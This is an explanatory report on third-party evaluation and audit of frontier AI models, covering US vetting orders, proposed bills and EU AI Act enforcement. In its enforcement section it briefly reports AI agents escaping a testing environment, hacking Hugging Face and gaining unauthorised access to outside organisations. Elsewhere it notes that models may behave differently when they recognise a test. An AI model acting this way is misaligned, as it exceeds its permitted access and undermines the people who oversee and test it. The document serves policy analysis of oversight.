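# Third-party evaluation and audit of AI models: the market created by pre-release vetting and post-release enforcement

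## Evaluation, audit and the two regimes

In third-party evaluation and audit of AI models, outside organisations test a model or check its developer's claims about it, so that other people can rely on the results. Many industries have an equivalent, such as accountants auditing company books or laboratories testing electrical appliances. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, financial statements or food supply chains. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that would do the auditing, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it is hard to dispute.

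Demand for such work is now growing faster than the rules for it. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary, and there is no official list of qualified auditors. There is also no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Desai (2026), the head of the assessment firm Schellman, objected in *Schellman CEO* that the accord behind the promise does not specify who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from stricter rules. Another commercial auditor asked for rules three days later, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026).

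Part of the trouble is vocabulary. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", but auditors do not ordinarily monitor models.

Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An audit checks a developer's claims, controls or legal compliance against stated criteria and ends in a signed opinion. In certification, a body attests that a product or company meets a published standard, usually for a limited period, and the holder can show the certificate to anyone. Assurance is the general term for all of these and covers anything that gives others grounds to rely on a claim. One product can combine several of them. For example, Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and the AI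 Underwriting Company that includes an accountant's examination of a firm's controls, a certificate for AI agents and quarterly technical retesting.

Who conducts an assessment also matters. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own model. In a second-party assessment, a customer examines it, such as a drug company that tests a model before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is neither the developer nor its customer and has no stake in the result. Taken strictly, the requirement to have no stake rules out much current practice, since an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has some stake in the result.

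*Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, said that internal assessors had better access to the relevant material than outsiders, and judged their methods more mature at the time. It still concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because companies may go easy on themselves. In May 2026 the US government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing AI safety claims as resting entirely on tests by the company or by vendors the company picks. That description is more accurate for private assessments, which Brundage and colleagues say are done under one-off contracts, rarely public,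 that let developers substantially influence timing, scope and publication.

### One claim, two kinds of check

Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot help a novice make a pathogen.

An evaluator tests the model itself. The cheapest test is a set of graded questions about laboratory work, including the troubleshooting that textbooks leave out, with experts' scores for comparison. The evaluator would want to run it on a version without safeguards, to measure what the model knows, and then on the public version, to measure how often a determined user can get past its refusals. A trial with people tests the claim more directly. The evaluator recruits volunteers with no training in biology, gives half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and compares how far they get on a harmless task that needs similar skills. The difference between the groups is the model's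 "uplift". Such trials are slow and expensive, which is one reason to start with the questions.

An auditor cannot audit the developer's claim as written, because it does not specify what the model's help is compared with, how much biology a novice may know, or which pathogens count. The developer has to restate it as something testable, such as "people without laboratory training who use the model for eight weeks complete no more of the task than people with a search engine". The auditor can then look for evidence of whether the developer tested the same model it is about to sell, ran every test it had planned, and reported the bad results along with the good. The auditor also checks whether the safeguards are switched on in every product, including those that partners sell. Finally, the auditor asks who inside the company can use the version without safeguards and whether a thief could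 copy it.

NTIA's audit questions are similar. They include whether a system's processes, controls and performance match the company's claims, and whether someone with enough authority, and no direct part in building the system, reviewed it internally. In the pathogen case, that reviewer would have seen the trial results before release and been able to stop the release.

The two checks can produce different results. A model might do well in the trial while the developer fails the audit because it changed the model afterwards and did not repeat the test. Or the developer might pass the audit because it followed its safety policy to the letter, while an evaluator finds that the policy's tests were too easy and the model is a capable tutor in virology. Brundage and colleagues emphasise the first kind of failure. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation because, they argue, risk comes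 from how models, computing hardware and governance interact, and a model can do harm even if the developer only uses it internally.

Evaluation and audit also call for different people. Technical evaluators understand model behaviour and methods of attack, while assurance professionals know how to weigh controls and records. Desai, whose firm comes from the assurance side, concedes that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system, which seems right.

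There is less agreement on how definite an auditor's opinion can be. One commenter told NTIA that if auditors may be liable for false assurance, as financial auditors are, an AI audit should come as close as possible to a yes-or-no question. The rewritten pathogen claim would allow such an audit. Without agreed standards, many audits will have to weigh several factors instead, and readers will need to know the scope and method to interpret the verdict.

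### Before release and after it

Governments want this evidence both before and after a model is released. In pre-deployment vetting, a government requires or requests checks before a developer releases a model. An official sees the uplift results before the public gets the model, and can object. In post-deployment enforcement, a government investigates breaches of duty once a model is in use, and can issue orders and penalties. For example, an official checks months later whether the developer's claim about novices was true, and penalises the developer if it was not.

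Economists draw a slightly different distinction, between regulation and liability, based on whether enforcement depends on harm. Officials ordinarily check compliance with regulation whether or not anyone has been harmed, while courts examine negligence only after harm occurs (Shavell 2012). A fine for a false safety claim is therefore regulation, even though it comes after release, and a lawsuit by the family of someone who died is liability. Post-deployment enforcement, in the broad sense, includes some of each.

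Real laws mix the two regimes further. A single statute can require a developer to publish a safety plan before release, punish it for departing from the plan afterwards, and leave victims free to sue. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) offers a good reason for this mixture, arguing that checks made in advance cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system, so post-release measures are also needed.

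### Shavell's account of liability and regulation

The classic account of when to use liability and when to use regulation is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. It names four considerations. The case for liability is stronger if firms know more about their risks than the authorities do, because liability leaves decisions about care to the firms. The case for regulation is stronger if a firm could not pay for all the harm it might do, or if it might never face a lawsuit. Administrative cost tends to favour liability, because courts act only after harm occurs.

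The year before, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had put the argument into algebra. A firm spends an amount x on care. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), and an accident does harm h. Society would like the firm to minimise

x + p(x) · h

but a firm whose only worry is a lawsuit will minimise

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where q is the chance that someone sues after an accident, y is the firm's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The two expressions agree only when a suit is certain and the firm can pay in full.

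In a hypothetical case, a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, so the expected loss is $100 million. Its developer has $2 billion in assets and cannot lose more than that. If the developer is certain to be sued over any such harm, its expected liability is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. If it has an even chance of escaping suit, the figure drops to $10 million. A $50 million safeguard that removed the risk completely would bring society a net gain of $50 million. But it would save the developer at most $20 million, so a developer that considered only its own money would decline it.

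Lawyers call a firm in this position judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence of the effect. Several of the six companies in the White House accord are worth far more than $2 billion, but that only raises the limit on what they could pay. An engineered pandemic could cost trillions, and its victims would struggle to trace it to someone's conversation with a particular model.

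Regulation avoids the cap because a firm must take the required care before it may operate. Its weakness in Shavell's model is that the regulator knows how risks vary across firms but cannot tell which firm poses which risk, so it must set one standard for all of them. Its best option is to require the care that suits a firm of average risk. Safer firms then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones too little.

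Shavell's numerical example has parties who would each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident, with every amount equally likely. If the regulator works alone, its best standard is $86.12 of care per party. The comparison with liability depends on how much the parties own and how likely a suit is:

| Assets | Chance of suit | Better if used alone | Best standard if used together |
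|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When lawsuits are a serious threat, the regulator can set a lower standard because the riskier parties will exceed it anyway. In the bottom row, the threat is so weak that no party does more than the standard requires, and liability adds nothing. Between these extremes, regulation and liability together work better than either alone. Shavell thought this roughly matched practice, since most risky activities face both and meeting the regulator's requirements does not generally protect a firm from being sued.

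Frontier AI doesn't fit neatly into this scheme because the possible harm is enormous and hard to trace, which favours regulation, while the developer knows much more about its model than any official does, which favours liability. The basic model also assumes that each firm knows its own risk, but an AI developer may not know until someone runs tests. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020) studies a firm that must pay to learn about a product before deciding whether to launch or drop it. If the regulator could impose unlimited penalties, the firm would do the socially optimal amount of investigation. A cap on liability rules this out. The developer in the example above has $20 million at stake while society has $100 million, so it has less reason to find out whether the true risk is 1% or 3%.

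### The risk that both regimes need to know

Both regimes depend on the risk a model poses, which cannot be observed directly. A regulator needs to know that risk to set a sensible standard or decide whether to object to a release. A court needs to know it to judge negligence, which usually involves comparing the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would have prevented. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that compulsory insurance can make a judgment-proof firm bear its expected losses through premiums that reflect its risk. Insurers need information about that risk to set such premiums. A measurement from an outsider trusted by regulators, courts and insurers would therefore be useful in both regimes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer make a related argument for measuring risk early, which is that society may benefit from generating information beforehand about how risky firms are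 and basing safety standards on it.

Once an outsider has confirmed the 1% figure, a regulator can require the $50 million safeguard and know that it is worth the money. But measurement does not solve every problem, because the developer still has only $2 billion.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody can yet measure the 1%. A trial might show that novices with the model got a fifth further than novices without it, but turning that result into the chance of a pandemic requires guessing how many people would try and what else would stop them. Even getting a valid trial result is hard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. For now, an outside evaluator can supply one important input to the risk estimate, and an auditor can confirm that the developer has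 not tampered with that input. The same organisation's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. An easy test with an independent firm's name on it would have that effect.

Developers have a reason to avoid a measurement that serves both regimes, because a report showing uplift before release becomes evidence of what the developer knew if there is an accident. Trade groups told NTIA that forcing companies to publish internal assessments would make them look less hard for problems, and the same could happen with outside assessments. The law could counter this by rewarding developers that submit to checks and meet the standard. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that compliance should reduce a firm's penalties in some situations and rule out tort liability in others. Ruling out liability looks risky for AI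 while the tests are this immature.

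## Testing before release and who carries it out

Vetting of frontier models in the United States is formally voluntary. Testing agreements announced by the Trump administration on 5 May 2026 give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, access to new models from several leading developers before release. The administration was already preparing a wider presidential order at the time. According to the accounting firm EY, it shelved one draft after White House officials and industry worried about the effect on innovation. That draft reportedly had a 90-day review window, according to Particle.news' *Trump Orders Voluntary 30-Day Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). PBS reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) that President Trump also postponed a signing ceremony because he was concerned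 that such a policy could weaken America's technological edge. He signed the final version, with a review window of up to 30 days, on 2 June.

### How vetting works under the June order

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a developer can start the process by asking the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities. Developers therefore cannot determine from public information whether their models qualify.

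If the model is above the threshold, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the date it plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Most summaries, including PBS's, wrongly describe the period as the month before public release. The public may in fact get the model well over a month after the government does. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could also give the government its model on a Friday, release it to partners on the Monday, and still comply with the order.

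The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. In a typical test, evaluators put the model in a closed network with hacking tools and a target, then record how far it gets and how much human help it needs. A model that recognises the test may behave differently from usual. Because the order provides for no biology benchmark, the pathogen claim in the previous section could go unchecked in this process, though CAISI could still test for biological risks under its own agreements.

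Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order does not require them to publish anything. The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework, which the White House declined to publish in August. Outsiders therefore know the framework's outline from the order but not its working rules, such as which version of a model testers receive or what happens when testers and the developer disagree.

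Officials cannot stop a release under the order, which expressly bars using its vetting provisions to create a compulsory licence. If testers find something alarming, they can only ask the developer to wait. But the government has other powers. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's Fable model in practice forced the company to withdraw it, and that this amounts to a de facto licensing regime. Developers will have that episode in mind when they decide whether to volunteer for testing.

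### Amodei's case for testing on the aviation model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the testing to be compulsory. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions and that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He says this is why Anthropic argued only for transparency laws in earlier years. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law would probably have missed the important ones.

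For Amodei, the situation changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability showed that frontier models pose real risks to banks and infrastructure. He expects biological risks to follow soon. His essay therefore compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly, and uses the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as its example of a regulator. Models above a threshold of computing power would be tested in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

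The company's accompanying proposal (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anyone with the figures can check whether a developer meets this threshold, unlike the NSA's classified one. The threshold also exempts small companies, which partly answers the suspicion that a large developer wants rules that only large developers can afford. Its weakness is that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

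Within six months of enactment, each covered developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's latest risk report unredacted, use its most capable models and get reasonable answers to questions. It would then publish a review of whether the redactions were justified and whether it disagrees with the developer's risk estimate. The developer could generally not restrict what the evaluator publishes, except to protect confidential information. Most outside testers now get much less access and freedom to publish.

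Anthropic's framework restricts release less than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design. Under the framework, the evaluator reviews a risk report that the developer issues at least every six months, so a model could come out in January and get its first outside review in June. Most of the remedies also come after deployment. The agency could fine a developer for deploying a model with inadequate safeguards, bar it from deploying further models until it corrects the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

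The framework offers lawmakers several ways to restrain the agency. One would let it act only if required documents were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked enough time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency's own view of the risk would not be enough. This protects developers from a hostile official. But when the paperwork is in order and the developer reports no significant risk, the agency cannot act unless a private evaluator disagrees, which gives developers a strong reason to look for a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment seems a better safeguard than ratings alone, because a developer that can choose among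 highly rated firms can still choose the most lenient.

*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that under the bill Anthropic later drafted, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to report it to the Commerce Department. The word "imminent" is a problem in a law about unreleased models. For example, it is unclear whether the model in the previous section, which had a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm at some unknown date, would qualify. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argued that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous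 release than it is today. Anthropic said it would revise the bill after the criticism, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

### Two bills that would make testing compulsory

Congress had been discussing a power to block AI models since at least September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a Senate draft that would have created this power and overridden state AI laws. Two stronger texts appeared in early December, and neither would override stronger state laws.

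Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems with the government's authority, would carry out the testing.

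The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release and before internal use. Testing before internal use matters if a company's own use of a model can do harm. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow. When the sponsors published an outline in November, Representative Sara Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", according to her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

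Oddly, the House bill is closer to what Schiff seemed to want in the autumn. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising ideas. An evaluator based inside the company can see how a model develops without waiting for a finished version. But an evaluator who works beside the developer's staff every day may come to adopt their views.

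| Scheme | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Federal agencies | Nobody, under the order itself | In force, voluntary |
| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | An agency, on listed grounds and possibly only through a court | Company proposal |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
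| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |

Neither bill is close to becoming law. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any unpassed bill lapses then, so Schiff will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help, but President Trump could veto either bill. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. The act's emergency power would apply almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. If the president signed it in March 2027, routine testing would begin around September 2028.

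### Delay, secrecy and licensing

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, replied to Amodei that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He warned that models would wait in long queues for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, pulled ahead (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

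A fixed testing delay does less harm than a growing queue. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every three months and the government holds each one for 30 days. Users get every model a month late, but they still get a new one every three months, because the developer trains the next model while officials test the last. The country loses one month of its lead, once. That loss is real, but modest if the tests catch anything serious. If testing takes longer than the gap between models, the wait grows with every release. Sacks's objection is therefore strong if the regulator is understaffed, but fairly weak otherwise.

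The law firm Skadden advised developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days.

Secrecy has some justification in cyber testing. If the government published its benchmark, developers could train their models to pass it, and attackers would learn which techniques worry the testers. Neither reason explains why the procedural rules must also be secret. While they are, outsiders cannot tell whether officials hold two companies' models to the same threshold, and the order gives companies no right enforceable in court. Anthropic's framework calls for consistent treatment of equally capable models and fast judicial review, and Amodei wants protection against political favouritism. All three would be difficult to deliver while the rules stay unpublished. Secrecy also deprives insurers and later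 investigators of evidence they could use.

Another concern is that voluntary vetting will turn into licensing. The White House has denied any such intention, saying in a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Skadden nonetheless thought the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The Fable episode suggests that the worry was justified, although the pressure came through export controls rather than the testing scheme. The episode is also an argument for legislation, because a statute could give companies the published criteria and clear, appealable decisions that an informal licensing system lacks.

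### Where private evaluators come in

Private firms can take part in vetting in three ways.

Third-party evaluators can work for the government as contractors, building tests or running them when officials are short-staffed. The developer then has no control over the evaluator's fee, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But work on a classified benchmark requires staff with security clearances, which will exclude many small research groups and most foreign ones.

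They can also work with the developer before the government sees the model. Anthropic does this voluntarily. In "An update on independent evaluators", it says that it is giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, the kind of access its employees have, and that it is in early discussions with several other organisations. Suppose a developer plans to give the government access to a model from 1 March and hand it to trusted partners on 31 March. If an outside evaluator finds a flaw in the safeguards in early February, the developer has time to repair it, whereas the same discovery by officials in late March could wreck the launch. The developer must make sure that the evaluator repeats the important tests on the final version, because the model may change after the early tests.

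In the third arrangement, a law requires the developer to use a qualified outside evaluator. The MONITOR Act and Amodei's proposal both include this requirement. It would create the most dependable demand, since a developer could not drop the evaluator in a bad year. The SAFE AI Act would largely rule out this arrangement. Under that bill, private firms would have to rely on government contracts and on developers that wanted a practice evaluation before the official evaluators reported.

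### Whether public testers will do the work themselves

Frontier developers are few, so perhaps the government should test all their models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, points out that with only about five laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private market. It would certainly be simpler, because there would be no private evaluators to license and developers could not shop around. Anthropic accepts that a government evaluator could eventually replace the private ones. If that happened soon, firms that specialise in pre-release testing would lose most of their business.

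According to the same critique, a release gate binds only as far as CAISI has the capacity to operate it. CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Its position is fragile because, as FedScoop notes, Congress has never formally authorised it, so a later administration could close it without a vote. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

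The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) adds testing capacity, but less than its size might suggest. It tests many of the same American models as CAISI, by agreement with the developers, so both tend to be busy in the same weeks.

Those busy weeks are the main difficulty for any public tester with a fixed staff. A small calculation shows why. All of its inputs are assumptions, and the team size is not CAISI's actual headcount:

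- Developers submit 24 covered models a year between them, an average of two a month.
- They choose their dates independently, so the number submitted in a month follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent events.
- Each 30-day window opens on the first of the month.
- A full test occupies eight specialists for all 30 days.
- The agency has 16 specialists, exactly enough for an average month.

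With an average of two, the chance of n submissions in a given month is

P(n) = e^(−2) · 2^n / n!

| Models submitted in the month | Chance | Specialists needed | Time for 16 specialists to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 68% | up to 16 | within 30 days |
| 3 | 18% | 24 | 45 days |
| 4 | 9% | 32 | 60 days |
| 5 or more | 5% | at least 40 | at least 75 days |

The agency has enough people on average, yet it falls behind in about one month in three. Staff cannot use quiet months to work ahead, because the models they will need to test do not exist yet. If five models arrive together, officials can test two properly and let the other three through, assign about three people to each model instead of the eight needed, or ask the last developer to wait 75 days. A voluntary scheme with a 30-day limit leaves only the first two options. Real peaks are probably worse, since rival companies often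 time their launches to compete with each other.

The agency could hire enough specialists for busy months. With 32, it could handle the testing in about 95% of months, but on average about half of the specialists would have no pre-release test to run. They could write new tests or examine older models instead. At an assumed $400,000 a year for each specialist, including computing, the team would cost $12.8 million, or roughly an eighth of the sum in the draft bill. If the eight specialists per model cover only cyber risks, and each of Amodei's other three areas needs eight more, the same peak requires 128 specialists and about $51 million a year. CAISI would have to pay for this out of a budget that also covers writing standards and monitoring AI progress, and it would compete with the laboratories for the same small pool of experts.

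So capacity alone does not guarantee a private market. CAISI could do most of the pre-release testing for a handful of developers if Congress appropriated the full $100 million and the agency managed to hire, but neither is likely in 2027.

People who accept this still disagree about what should happen in the meantime. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government gradually hand the work to approved private assurers if a healthy market develops, but always keep the authority to act when they fail. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* would license private verifiers from the start, because adequate tests do not exist yet and somebody has to invent them quickly. But government scientists can invent tests too. The case for private firms depends on competition producing better tests, when it could just as easily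 produce cheaper and easier ones. ARI's sequence looks safer, because officials who have run the tests themselves will more easily spot a private evaluator that runs them badly.

Private evaluators would face the same peaks in demand because they serve the same few laboratories. If five models arrive in March, a firm with 16 specialists is in the same position as an agency with 16. But a firm can more easily fill the quiet months with other clients, such as insurers, banks that want to test a model before buying it, and smaller developers that no frontier law covers. A firm that relied on pre-release tests alone would have to charge enough in its busy months to pay idle staff in the others.

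## Enforcement after release and the evidence it needs

Pre-release tests come in bursts and finish within weeks, while an enforcement case can start at any time and run for years. A case usually begins with a sign of trouble, such as an accident, a complaint or a tip from an employee. The agency then demands documents. If the documents leave doubt, specialists examine the model or the company's systems, and the agency decides whether the company broke the law. It may fine the company or order it to fix the problem, and it then monitors whether the company complies.

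Both sides can buy outside expertise along the way:

| Step | What the agency might buy | What the developer might buy |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Briefings on new models and incidents | An investigation of its own incident |
| Demand for documents | Help in judging technical answers | Evaluations and audits, ideally finished long before |
| Technical assessment | Tests, testing software and people to run them | A repeat of the agency's tests |
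| Finding | Experts to explain the results | Experts to challenge them |
| Remedy | A test of the repair | A test of the repair before the agency's |
| Monitoring | Further tests | An assessor whom the agency accepts |

The European Union has written rules for most of these steps and is now using them for the first time.

### What European law requires of developers

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. These providers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and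 report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. *AI Audits*, a memo from September 2025, points out that these requirements do not include a general duty to hire an outside auditor.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but for a year nobody could enforce them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could only engage with developers informally until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to compel them to comply. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

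The European Commission's AI Office is small for the job. The unit that holds the new enforcement powers has 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for all of the office's AI safety staff.

### The first signals and demands

The AI Office has set up several ways to hear about breaches. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a complaint tool, a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. The office also has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert it about a model by simple majority vote. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* notes that an alert allows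 the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and ask for remedies.

The first big signals came from accidents. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By 31 July Commission officials were in talks with both companies, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

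Formal requests followed on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request. That is nearly one company for every member of the enforcing unit. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received none because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

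The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the requests address "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Of these, external evaluation matters most to third-party evaluators, because a regulator that can impose fines is now asking developers about it.

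The Act may not apply to these incidents. Lawyers told journalists that its research exemption covers testing, and both companies' models were being tested when they broke into other people's systems. The exemption applies only before a developer puts a model on the market, and it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But an accidental escape from a laboratory may not count as a test at all. Whether the Act applies may depend largely on facts that an outside investigator could establish from the logs, such as which version of the model escaped and whether customers already had it.

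### Access to the model and the choice of experts

If documents do not settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation either to check a provider's compliance when the information the office has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before asking for access, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards.

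The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the enforcement procedure. The Commission can request source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. To keep its tests secret, the Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record them.

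The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, which may produce a standing list, or through public procurement, or it can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. In judging independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as any contract the expert has had with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months.

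Suppose a developer paid an evaluator for a pre-release test in March, and in October the Commission needs an expert for a case against that developer's rival. The March contract counts against the evaluator even though the rival had no part in it. The regulation does not automatically disqualify an evaluator with such a contract, and with so few specialists available, the Commission may sometimes have to appoint one anyway. But developers can object to an expert, and the rival could easily cite the March contract.

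The Scientific Panel only partly avoids the problem. According to the European Commission, the panel's members serve in a personal capacity and publish declarations of interest. They include Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI. Both organisations evaluate frontier models.

### What the Commission has bought so far

The European Commission began buying expertise before it had the power to enforce. Its tender notice, *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider social harms. The sixth covers software for testing agents. Contractors on the risk lots help the office define dangerous scenarios and thresholds, and build tests that the Commission keeps private. They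 run complex evaluations on demand, including simulated attacks and uplift studies like the one in the pathogen example.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners in the three-year project, along with three subcontractors. SecureBio had earlier won a contract from CAISI for biological evaluations (SecureBio, 2026), so it now supplies both the American and the European testers.

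The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the whole tender at €9.08 million. If the six lots were equal and each ran for three years, each would bring in about €500,000 a year. At the $400,000 per specialist assumed for CAISI in the previous section, that would pay for fewer than two people, and six organisations share the CBRN lot. Such a contract gives an evaluator experience and standing with a regulator, but it could not support a sizeable firm.

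### From findings to remedies

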